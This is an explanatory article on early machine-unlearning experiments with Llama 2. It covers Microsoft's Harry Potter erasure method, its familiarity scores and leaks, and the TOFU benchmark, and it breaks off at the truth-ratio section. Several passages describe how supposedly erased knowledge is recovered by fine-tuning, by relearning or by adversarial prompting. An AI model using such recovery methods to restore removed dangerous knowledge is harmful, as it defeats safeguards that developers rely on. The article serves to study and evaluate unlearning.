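# Llama 2 in early language model unlearning experiments: Harry Potter, TOFU and the tests of whether knowledge was removed

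## What unlearning means and why researchers used Llama 2

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if its developer had never used certain training data. Two of the first widely used unlearning experiments on chat models used Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in July 2023. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), published that October, described an attempt at Microsoft to erase J.K. Rowling's novels from Llama 2. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), published the following January, set a more controlled task, in which a model first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then must forget some of them. Other researchers have since questioned, probed and retrained models from both experiments to find out whether the knowledge was gone or only no longer appeared in the models' answers.

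### Weights, tokens and logits

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. For any text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats. For example, before Eldan and Russinovich altered the Llama 2 chat model, they measured a probability of about 22% for "magic" after the words "Harry Potter studies".

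Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and keeps nudging the weights in whatever direction makes the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller dataset, to instil a manner of answering or a new subject. Neither procedure files a fact under an address. A sentence about Hogwarts shifts a great many weights slightly, and the same weights also serve for grammar and geography, so there is no entry to delete afterwards. ("Know" and "forget" are shorthand here for what someone can get out of a model, by prompting it or by working on its weights.)

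### Why a developer might want a model to forget

Eldan and Russinovich were mainly concerned with copyright. Web-scale training datasets often contain copyrighted books, and by 2023 several AI companies were facing lawsuits over their training data.

An older motive for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take this to cover the trained model as well as the dataset, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that this reading is still very much in dispute. Maini and colleagues wanted to imitate the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather a chatbot did not answer questions about them.

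Another reason for unlearning is to remove dangerous knowledge. Developers train chat models to refuse help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but users can get around these refusals with a carefully written prompt (a jailbreak) or a little fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that removing the knowledge from a model's weights would give stronger assurance than training it to refuse.

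These motives require different results. A publisher may be satisfied once passages from a novel stop appearing in answers. Someone who never consented to the use of their data may care about the training set and hardly at all about outputs. If a model that anyone can download has weapons knowledge, safe answers to ordinary questions offer little protection, because a hostile user can fine-tune the model to try to recover that knowledge.

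Removing data from the training set also does not guarantee that related content will stay out of a model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's personal photographs of him. Similarly, a language model trained without Rowling's novels could presumably still learn who Ron Weasley is from reviews and encyclopedia articles.

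### Exact and approximate unlearning

The surest method is to delete the data and train again from scratch. Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the data to be kept the retain set. Exact unlearning guarantees, as retraining on the retain set alone does, that the forget set had no influence on the model's weights. Some exact methods require less than full retraining, but developers have to build them into the original training run. Approximate unlearning changes the weights of a finished model, usually by fine-tuning, to try to bring it close to the model that retraining would have produced. Some approximate methods come with a mathematical proof of how close they get, but nearly all of these methods are for classifiers, not text generators. Eldan and Russinovich call their method approximate, and neither they nor Maini and colleagues offer such a proof.

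Bogen and colleagues would not call most of these methods removal. They use that word for methods that act on the training data, and they call fine-tuning a language model away from some content "output suppression", which they consider closer to ordinary safety training. This is a sensible warning for lawyers, but it uses a definition to answer a question that experiments can investigate. It is more useful here to define the two words by outcome. Knowledge is suppressed if it no longer appears in normal answers but someone with the weights can recover it, and removed if it can't be recovered without teaching it to the model again.

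Deeb and Roger define removal precisely. For a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, let *Y* be the answer, *θ* the weights after training and *U* the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) is zero, which means that the weights after unlearning contain no information about which answer is true. If the organization had been founded in 1949, the final weights would not have been predictably different. Nobody can compute the mutual information directly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers need a proxy.

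### The never-trained model as a control

Researchers can test unlearning by comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. Maini and colleagues call the latter the retain model, and much of the literature calls retraining the "gold standard". The two models should match in behaviour and statistics, but their weights need not be identical, since even two training runs on the same data give different models.

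A model can match the outputs of one that never learned something and still retain traces of that knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's output probabilities until the two sets of probabilities almost matched. By any test of outputs on that data, this was close to perfect unlearning of Korean. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the imitator learned the language much faster than the oracle did. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same oracle, relearned at about the oracle's pace, so the first imitator's advantage must have come from its old weights. The same thing happened with arithmetic in place of Korean. These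 models are about seventy times smaller than the smallest Llama 2, but one clear case is enough to show that matching behaviour does not prove removal.

If unlearning removed the content, the model should relearn it no faster than a model that was never trained on it. To test this, researchers fine-tune both models on the same data with the same settings and compare how quickly each learns the content. If the data contain the forgotten facts, both models will eventually learn them, so only the difference in speed is informative. If the data don't contain the facts, the model that never saw them should learn nothing about them, and anything the unlearned model regains was still in it before fine-tuning.

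The control matters because relearning speed means little by itself. Deeb and Roger observe that if a fact returns after fifty training steps, nobody can tell from that number alone whether the fact was hidden or the model learned it afresh. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, which divides the unlearned model's relearning time by that of a retrained model. A value near 1 is good, and a value far below 1 suggests leftover information. *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) still uses this approach, taking the slow relearning of a retain-only model as the target for its method.

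Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it. Some training methods are designed to make later fine-tuning slow or difficult, so a model trained with one could pass with its knowledge intact.

TOFU can supply the control easily. The invented authors enter the model only through fine-tuning, so a researcher can fine-tune a fresh copy of Llama 2 on just the authors to be kept and get a model that was never trained on the forgotten ones. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues further fine-tuned such a model on questions and answers that did not give the forgotten authors' full names. It produced none of those names at any point they checked, up to 47 training steps, while unlearned models fine-tuned on the same data began to produce them again.

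No such control exists for Harry Potter. Building one would mean pretraining Llama 2 again without the novels, on data that only Meta holds, after deciding whether fan sites and plot summaries should also be excluded. Researchers have used substitutes. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses ICLM-7B, whose pretraining did not include the books, but any gap between it and an unlearned Llama 2 could come from the many other differences between the two models. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, compare Microsoft's model with the unaltered Llama 2. This measures how much of the original knowledge comes back, not how much a model trained without the books would have shown. Deeb and Roger split the facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other, then fine-tune on one and test on the other.

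### Llama 2

Research on unlearning in language models predates Llama 2. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) reversed the usual training step to make chosen passages less probable, using GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They wanted to protect privacy, and they counted a passage as forgotten once it was no easier to extract than text the model had never seen.

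Llama 2 was larger and came in a version for conversation. The paper that accompanied its release, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), describes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta did not release a fourth, with 34 billion, because it had not had time to test it enough for safety. Each released size comes as a base model, which continues text, and as a chat model, which Meta fine-tuned on example dialogues and on human judgments of its answers. Pretraining covered 2 trillion tokens. For the 7B model, it took 184,320 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 21 years on a single chip.

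Anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download Llama 2's weights. Serious unlearning experiments of this kind need the weights, because fine-tuning changes them and most of the later audits read or retrain them. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes that Llama 2 also came with a commercial licence, whereas the first LLaMA's was non-commercial. Meta wrote the Llama 2 licence itself, and Interconnects' *llama 2 from meta*, a newsletter post from the week of the release, denied that the model was truly open source, though that distinction made little difference for laboratory work.

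The Llama 2 models used were also small enough for experiments on modest hardware. Eldan and Russinovich report that their erasure took about one GPU-hour, though elsewhere in the paper they give half an hour on four A100s, which is two GPU-hours. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two A6000 cards, which a university group could afford.

Llama 2 also suited the experiment because its knowledge of Harry Potter was easy to see. In the Microsoft web post that accompanied their paper, also titled *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich describe giving the original model the bland opening "When Harry went back to school that fall," and getting a detailed story set in Rowling's world. The source of that knowledge is uncertain because Meta did not publish the training data. Touvron and colleagues describe it only as a new mix of publicly available sources, without data from Meta's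 own products. The post cites claims that the mix included books3, a collection of copyrighted books that contains the Harry Potter series, but does not confirm them. The experiment therefore tried to undo training on texts that Eldan and Russinovich could not show Meta had used, and they could not rule out that the same facts had also come from thousands of other pages.

Four kinds of Llama 2 model recur in what follows:

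- **Llama-2-7b-chat**, Meta's unaltered 7B chat model and the starting point for most of the others.
- **The WHP model**, which Microsoft released as Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter. Eldan and Russinovich often write just "Llama2-7b" for its parent, but their comparisons are with the chat version, and Lynch and colleagues likewise identify it as a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat.
- **The TOFU checkpoint**, a 7B chat model after fine-tuning on all 200 invented authors. It still has everything to forget, and unlearning starts from it.
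- **Llama 2 models that other researchers unlearned themselves.** *Harry Potter is Still Here!* covers the 7B and 13B sizes, for instance, and Yoon and colleagues applied a Harry Potter erasure of their own to the 7B base model.

Results on the last kind do not necessarily apply to the WHP model, even when they also concern Harry Potter, because the researchers often used a different erasure method, forget data or starting model.

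## How Microsoft researchers tried to erase Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich announced their experiment on 4 October 2023, less than three months after Meta released Llama 2. They chose Harry Potter partly so that other people could check the result. Russinovich told Bloomberg that almost anyone can think of a prompt to test whether a model knows the books, since even people who haven't read them know some of the plot and characters (repeated in MediaPost's *How Harry Potter At Hogwarts Helped Microsoft AI Researchers Prove A Point*). In December 2023, the Japan Times reported that a growing number of researchers were using the series in AI experiments. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) still uses all seven books, with Qwen3.5-27B, which is almost four times the size of the model Eldan and Russinovich used.

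Eldan and Russinovich could not retrain Llama 2 without the novels, so for each token in the books they estimated the "generic prediction", which is what a model that had never seen the novels would have predicted. Llama 2 could then learn these estimates through ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the method is devoted to producing the estimates.

### Why they did not reverse the loss

Training lowers a number called the loss. For each token, the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An obvious way to unlearn a text is to flip the sign of the loss, so that training makes the text less likely. Jang and colleagues had done this with smaller models, and it later became a standard objective in the TOFU experiments, where it was called gradient ascent. Eldan and Russinovich report that it did not look promising for Harry Potter, and they use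 two example sentences to explain why.

In one example, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is". A model can predict the next word, "Harry", without training on Rowling's books, because the name appears at the start of the sentence. Penalizing this correct prediction during training damages the model's understanding of "my name is" without removing its knowledge of the plot. Predicting most tokens in a novel likewise takes a general command of English.

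The other sentence is "Harry Potter's two best friends are". Here the prediction does depend on the books, and Llama 2 gives almost 100% of the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Reversing the loss works slowly here because the gradient of −log *p* with respect to the correct token's logit is *p* − 1. If the model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.99, the gradient has a size of only 0.01. Many repetitions would eventually lower the probability of "Ron", but then the most likely token would be "Hermione". A reversed loss lowers the probability of one word without supplying a replacement, and Eldan and Russinovich wanted to supply one.

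### The reinforced model

There was no known way to untrain Llama 2 on the Harry Potter books, but training it on them further was easy. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the chat model for three passes over the forget set, the text they wanted it to forget, and called the result the reinforced model. This model produced details from the novels with very little prompting. It continued "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione and "The scar on his" with "forehead", though neither prompt mentioned the novels.

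They had no use for this model as a product. They wanted to compare its logits with those of the original model (the baseline) on the same text. A token whose logit rises after extra training on Harry Potter is probably one that the books make likely, and a token whose logit stays put is probably generic. The formula that turns this into a prediction is

*v*_generic = *v*_baseline − α · ReLU(*v*_reinforced − *v*_baseline)

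Each *v* is a list of logits, one per token in the vocabulary. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The coefficient α scales the penalty for an increase, and Eldan and Russinovich used α = 5.

Suppose that a sentence about Harry breaks off just before the name of a friend, and that three tokens are in the running. With made-up logits, the calculation goes like this:

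| Token | Baseline logit | Reinforced logit | Increase | Generic logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 |
| Hermione | 9 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 9 − 5 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| her | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The word "her" has the largest generic logit, so it becomes the label the model is trained to predict here. This rules out both friends' names at once, which a reversed loss could not do.

The ReLU matters because reinforcement also lowers some logits. If a fourth token, "pizza", had a baseline logit of 4 and a reinforced logit of 3, its generic logit without the ReLU would be 4 − 5 × (−1) = 9, and "pizza" would become the label merely because the books make it less likely. Eldan and Russinovich say only that the version with the ReLU seems to work better and that they were interested in the logits that rose.

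The comparison fails in two situations. Sometimes the reinforced model, which has learned a scene in more detail, changes the order of two book-specific tokens. If "Hermione" rises from 9 to 10.5 while "Ron" falls from 10 to 9.5, the formula lowers the score of "Hermione" but leaves "Ron" at 10, so "Ron" remains the top prediction. More often, the prompt already contains a name such as Dumbledore, and the original model scores a Harry Potter continuation so highly that further training hardly changes its logits, leaving little or no increase to subtract. This is a serious gap because the model reveals the most about the books in passages full of famous names.

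### The dictionary of anchor terms

To cover those passages, Eldan and Russinovich replaced Harry Potter's name with an ordinary one. The original model continues "Harry Potter studies" with magic or wizardry, but when the name is ordinary, it continues with something like art or the sciences. That second continuation is a reasonable guess at what a model without knowledge of the books would write about Harry, and the model produces it without any extra training.

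Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, random passages from the books and asked it to list expressions specific to the series, with a replacement for each that would fit the sentence but not belong to the series. They call the original expressions anchor terms and the replacements generic translations. The combined dictionary has about 1,500 entries. "Harry" becomes "Jon", "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball", and "house-elves" becomes "magic servants". Some entries are whole phrases, such as "I solemnly swear that I am up to no good", which becomes a promise to cause mischief.

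Most of these replacements stay within the genre. A story about Jon at Mystic Academy is still about a boy at a school for magic, so the labels steer the model toward generic fantasy. The finished model's answers fit this. It completed a sentence about the wizards' emergency transport with "Magic Express", where the original model had answered "Knight Bus".

Eldan and Russinovich describe their aim as breaking the link between Harry Potter and magic or Hogwarts. Training therefore has to show the model the real names and teach it an ordinary continuation. A simpler method would have been to give the model's internal representation of the word "Harry" the values that belong to "Jon", but this would have left the story in the model under another name. They rejected it because anyone could undo it by swapping the two names in the prompt and swapping them back in the answer.

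Replacing terms can teach the model to contradict itself. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the input keeps the original words but the labels come from the translated text, so the model would learn to say that Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found such inconsistencies in models trained this way and made two changes. When an anchor term appeared more than once in a block of text, they counted only its first appearance in training. They also lowered the logits of any replacement whose original had already occurred in the block, which made "Jon" an unlikely label after "Harry" had appeared. A smaller problem was matching positions between the two texts, because Llama 2 splits "Harry" into tokens differently depending on whether a space comes before it, and a term and its replacement often have different numbers of tokens.

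### Putting the two together

The full procedure runs the original model on the translated text and the reinforced model on the untranslated text, then puts both sets of logits into the formula. In the simpler version, both models process the same text. The change seems to fix both of that version's weaknesses. On a translated sentence about Jon's best friends, the original model probably scores neither friend much higher than the other. Suppose it gives "Ron" and "Hermione" a logit of 3 each, while the reinforced model, whose text still contains Harry's name, gives each about 12. The increase is about 9 for both, so both fall to around −42. It no longer matters which of the two the reinforced model scores higher, or that the original model's prediction was already near certain when the text contained Harry's name.

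At each position, the token with the highest resulting logit becomes the label. The last stage is ordinary fine-tuning of the original chat model, with the unaltered text of the books as input and the generic labels as the correct answers. In an example from the paper, Hermione is talking and clutching at someone, who is "Ron" in the book and "her" in the labels. One "Harry" becomes "Jack", the first token of "Ravenclaw" becomes "the", and "wands" becomes "gaze" in a sentence where the characters direct their wands. The model has already processed "Hermione" and "Ron" when it reaches the position labelled "Jack", so it learns to give a generic continuation in contexts that would otherwise prompt a Harry Potter one.

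The forget set contained 2.1 million tokens from the novels and 1 million tokens of synthetic text about them, including discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries. Eldan and Russinovich split it into blocks of 512 tokens and made two passes over it in the final stage, at a third of the learning rate they had used for the reinforced model. Their stated settings imply 128 blocks per step, so two passes should take about 95 steps, but the researchers report results up to step 120 and recommend roughly 150. The discrepancy probably matters little, because most of the scores had nearly stopped changing by step 80.

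It is also unclear whether either of the paper's two compute figures, one and two GPU-hours, includes the three passes for the reinforced model. GPT-4's work on the dictionary took additional compute. Even several times the larger figure would be negligible compared with pretraining, so the claim that the method takes little compute holds.

### How they scored familiarity

Eldan and Russinovich created two measures of how much knowledge of Harry Potter remained in the model, both called familiarity scores.

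The completion score uses 300 prompts. For each, GPT-4 received a passage of about 300 words from the books and wrote an unfinished sentence that someone who knew the series could complete. Some prompts name the main characters and others only hint, for instance with a three-headed dog. The model under test completes all 300. GPT-4 then looks for references in each completion that were not already in the prompt, and gives a grade from 0 to 3:

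- **3** for a name or detail that is unique to Harry Potter;
- **2** for something typical of its themes, such as wizards, that the prompt did not suggest;
- **1** for what might be a lucky guess;
- **0** for no sign of familiarity.

Only the top two grades count towards the score, and a 3 counts five times as much as a 2. Lynch and colleagues, who got the evaluation prompts from Eldan, give the formula as (*n*₃ + 0.2 *n*₂) / *N*, where *n*₃ and *n*₂ are the numbers of completions graded 3 and 2, and *N* is the total number of completions.

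The probability score is based on the model's next-token probabilities rather than its generated text. Eldan and Russinovich picked 30 prompts for which the next token would reveal whether the model knew the books, and sorted the plausible tokens by hand into book-specific and generic ones. The score is the total probability of the book-specific tokens, averaged over the prompts.

The completion score has several weaknesses. The unaltered Llama 2 knew the books well but scored only 0.290 out of a possible 1, or 87 revealing completions out of 300. Even a model that knows the books therefore completes most of these prompts without showing it. The score also measures whether a model volunteers Rowling's vocabulary, which the training labels are designed to prevent. Lynch and colleagues raise this objection and argue that the score may particularly favor this method. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the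 dictionary and the prompts and also graded the answers, so it could overlook the same expression more than once.

Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4's grades while searching for good settings, but found them inaccurate and inspected the final model's completions by hand. Lynch and colleagues later scored the released WHP model with a newer version of GPT-4 and got 0.09. This was 77% below their score for Llama 2, which implies that Llama 2 scored about 0.39. The drop is still large, but 0.09 is more than ten times the score in the original paper, so scores from different graders are evidently not interchangeable.

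In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) lowered the familiarity score without changing the models' weights. They put a short instruction before each of the 300 prompts, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the series. This halved the score of the 7B Llama 2 chat model. Twenty steps of fine-tuning lowered that model's score further, but the 13B model with the instruction scored lower than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 with the instruction scored lower than every Llama 2 model, including the fine-tuned ones. Since the instruction left all the knowledge in the weights, a low familiarity score can't by itself show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

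The instruction lowered the 7B model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 0.577 to 0.189, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.557. Fine-tuning was clearly the better way to stop Llama 2 7B from talking about Harry Potter while leaving it otherwise usable.

### What the scores showed

Eldan and Russinovich measured the model every 20 steps. The table shows some of these measurements and the model's scores on general benchmarks they used to check for damage, where higher is better. The last column shows a version trained with the dictionary alone, which they tuned until its completion score matched that of the full method.

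| Measure | Original | 20 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps | Dictionary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.007 | same as full method |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.011 | 0.006 | not given |
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.416 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
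| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.665 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

A completion score of 0.007 corresponds to two fully revealing answers among the 300, or about ten with only a faint hint of wizardry. Over 120 steps, benchmark scores fell by between 0.6 percentage points on WinoGrande and 2.6 on ARC-challenge. Some of this may be noise, since scores on two of the tests rose by about a point in the first 20 steps. The abstract's description of performance as "almost unaffected" is fair for general ability, but none of these benchmarks covers fantasy fiction or British folklore, where side effects would be most likely.

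The model's completions also changed. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. It described his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon, and wrote that Ron and Hermione went to the park to play basketball.

Individual predictions faded at very different speeds. The completion score fell by 86% in the first 20 steps, but the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" had barely changed by then. It was still 8% at step 80 and disappeared only at step 120. In another prompt, Harry is going up the headmaster's tower to tell his news to a professor, whose name the model must predict. The original model put 72% on the token "D", for Dumbledore, and the rest on "McG", for McGonagall. After 20 steps, 25% had moved to "S" and 4% to "Qu", which look like the beginnings of Snape and Quirrell. The method was temporarily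 replacing one book-specific name with others, as the researchers had feared a reversed loss would do. By step 40, "D", "McG" and "Qu" had vanished and "S" was down to 5%.

The results are harder to interpret for a prompt about the scar that a character feels during a Defence Against the Dark Arts class. The original model predicted "forehead" with certainty. At step 120, it gave "hand" a probability of 62% and the first token of "forehead" 19%. That 19% may be a remnant of the books or what any model would predict about a scar, and only a comparison with a model that had never seen the novels could distinguish the two.

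Eldan and Russinovich also ran their method on Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion weights that had been trained only on synthetic data. They first mixed the Harry Potter material into its data so that there was something to unlearn. Phi-1.5 without that material would have been a fairly good control for a model never trained on Harry Potter, apart from any mentions of the series in the synthetic data. They report only that the results on Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 were qualitatively very similar, and present those for Llama 2.

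### Which ingredient did the work

Eldan and Russinovich tested each half of the method separately. Using the reinforced model without the dictionary, they never reduced the completion score by more than "a factor of 0.3", which presumably means 30%, whatever settings they tried. This version had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". That would be expected if the original model is already certain of the answer, because further training then adds nothing to subtract.

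The dictionary alone could match the full method's familiarity score, but it reduced general ability more. The largest difference was on WinoGrande, where the dictionary alone scored 0.61 and the full method scored 0.657. The dictionary therefore accounted for most of the erasure, and adding the reinforced model made it possible to erase as much with less damage.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, offer an explanation of why swapping names works at all. They treat what is true about a person as a hidden variable *E*, which influences both a text *X* about that person and its continuation *Y*. A model with no knowledge of the person should predict *Y* from the text alone, averaging over everything that might have been true:

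*p*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σₑ *p*(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *E* = *e*) · *p*(*E* = *e*)

The "do" means that the text is taken as fixed and not used as evidence about which facts are true. A trained model gives only one term of this sum, the one for the real facts. Changing the name in the text gives another. For example, to make a model forget the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, one can run it on "Paul Marston was born in" and treat the result as a prediction for a Wattenbach who had lived a different life.

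On this account, Eldan and Russinovich estimated the whole sum from a single term, because each name had a single replacement. Liu and colleagues average over 20 names. They also change the replacement name back to the real one wherever it appears in the predictions, which prevents the "my name is Jon" error. They tested this by making Llama-2-7b-chat forget up to 100 real but little-known people, and their method clearly outperformed their version of the WHP method. However, they could not obtain the original code, so their version rebuilt the name swap but left out the reinforced model, which is half of the WHP method.

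Whether an unlearned model invents answers depends a good deal on the choice of labels. In their web post, Eldan and Russinovich attribute the inventions to Llama 2 itself rather than to unlearning, and Llama 2 does invent facts about unfamiliar people. But when Liu and colleagues averaged the labels over many names, the same chat model answered more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people by indicating that it had no information. No single made-up life dominated the labels any more, so "I don't know" became a likely answer. This result may be easier to get with obscure historians than with Harry Potter.

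### Leaks, limits and an invitation

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. When they asked the model for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series. When asked for the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents, it answered "Mudblood", as the original model did. They stress that all the leaks were Wikipedia-level knowledge that didn't require reading the books. They suspect that this knowledge survived because the forget set did not cover the wider Harry Potter franchise, such as its merchandise and theme park.

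That explanation fits these examples poorly, because both words come from the novels and "Hogwarts" was in the dictionary. "Hogwarts" more likely leaked because a request for a list of schools looks nothing like the text the model trained on. If so, the erasure depends on the form of the prompt. "Mudblood" came up in a sentence much like those in the books, so GPT-4 may have left the word out of the dictionary.

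The researchers also warned that testing a model by its completions could miss more adversarial ways of extracting information. They thought the distinctive names in Rowling's books probably made the task easier, and they were unsure whether the method would work on a textbook, which has fewer such names and contains ideas that can't be replaced using a dictionary. Another limit was that they relied on GPT-4's knowledge of the series to build the dictionary. Preliminary experiments suggested that a model without this knowledge could still pick out the terms, but the researchers left a proper study for later.

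The researchers also expected the method to remove too much, such as knowledge of the Wikipedia article on the series as well as the novels. They proposed fine-tuning the model on whatever it should have kept, which they assumed would be easy but did not test. This is risky if the knowledge is only suppressed, because training on the article might bring back more than the article contains.

Addressing copyright concerns may not require a model to forget who Harry Potter is, and Russinovich later took up a narrower goal. In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) try to stop a model from reciting a text while preserving its ability to understand and discuss it. At regularly spaced tokens in a memorized passage, they train the model toward its own next-best alternatives, so that any recitation soon departs from the original. They hold its predictions steady elsewhere in the passage. They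 tested four newer models, including two versions of Llama 3.1, on excerpts from the first Harry Potter book and nine other well-known works. The longest match between a model's output and the original fell to between 2 and 5 words. Russinovich and Salem acknowledge that a determined attacker might still extract the text, and they aim only to prevent copying in ordinary use.

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich did not think they could verify the erasure on their own. They compared checking an erasure to jailbreaking, since both depend on someone trying hard to make the model fail. So they published the weights of the WHP model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and in the post they asked readers to try to recover the erased knowledge and report back. According to MediaPost, Eldan repeated the request on X, inviting people to "break it by making it spit out Harry Potter content". Within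 weeks, in October, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) reported that the WHP model could still answer questions about the books correctly, including what kind of animal Hedwig is.

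## TOFU: invented authors and a measurable target

Eldan and Russinovich had no retain model to compare with the WHP model. Maini and colleagues made sure they would have one by inventing the people a model would have to forget.

Maini and colleagues also thought Harry Potter was an unrepresentative test case. Forgetting a superhero or a former US president is hard to define because their names appear all over the web, and removing public figures from a model matters less. The researchers expected deletion requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents. A developer should have a better chance of removing facts about such people without damaging the rest of the model.

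### Two hundred invented authors

GPT-4 wrote the dataset. In a trial run, Maini and colleagues asked it for 50 fictional authors without specifying anything about them. Most of the authors it produced were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975 and in August. Their books had titles full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers", and their style was usually "magical". The researchers worried that these patterns came from GPT-4's training data, and that another model might therefore guess some of the facts without reading the biographies.

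For the final dataset, the researchers set each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations. They also took words for the book titles from randomly chosen books in a Goodreads dataset. GPT-4 made up the rest and wrote 20 questions with detailed answers about each author. One invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City in 1956 to a florist and a game developer, and wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*.

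TOFU has 4,000 questions, 20 about each of its 200 invented authors. The benchmark has three versions, or splits, in which the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and remember the rest. The forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions.

The invented authors still have enough in common for a model to learn about some of them by studying others. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned the biographies into 2,000 multiple-choice questions for *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, a paper that shares three authors with TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions, and its accuracy rose significantly on questions about people it had never seen. Some of the gain may come from practice with the multiple-choice format, but Feng and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations in the data. Either way, a retain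 model can also guess some of the answers, so an unlearned model should be compared with the retain model rather than expected to show zero knowledge.

### How Llama 2 learned the facts

Maini and colleagues made the TOFU checkpoint by fine-tuning Llama 2 for five passes over all 4,000 questions, computing the loss only on the answers. They used ROUGE-L recall to check that it had learned the material. This metric finds the longest series of words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, and divides its length by the length of the reference answer. Llama 2 scored 0.3640 before fine-tuning and 0.9849 afterwards, so it could repeat the answers almost word for word. Phi-1.5, the other model in the study, went from 0.4399 to 0.8693.

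A model that had no information about the authors still scored 0.3640 because TOFU's answers repeat much of the question's wording. One reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Replacing the last two words with "Romance" would make the answer wrong, but it would still match eight of the ten words and score 0.8. The correct answer "Historical Fiction", without the rest of the sentence, would score 0.2. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), including Maini, make the same objection to ROUGE on TOFU in *OpenUnlearning*.

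### Model utility

An unlearning method can always succeed by wrecking the model, so TOFU also measures what the model has kept. Besides the forget set, there are three sets of questions at increasing distance from it:

- **Retain Set:** the invented authors that the model should remember.
- **Real Authors:** writers who exist and whom the model knew before fine-tuning.
- **World Facts:** general knowledge.

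Unlearning that affects more than its target should damage the Retain Set first and World Facts last. Maini and colleagues mention that unlearning invented biographies can make a model get biographical questions about Barack Obama wrong.

Each of the three sets yields three scores between 0 and 1: the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L, and a score derived from the truth ratio. Real Authors and World Facts use multiple-choice options for the probability score, which is the correct option's probability divided by the total probability of all the options. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

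The researchers chose a harmonic mean so that high scores could not offset a very low one. If eight of the nine scores are 0.9 and the other is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80, but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

### The truth ratio

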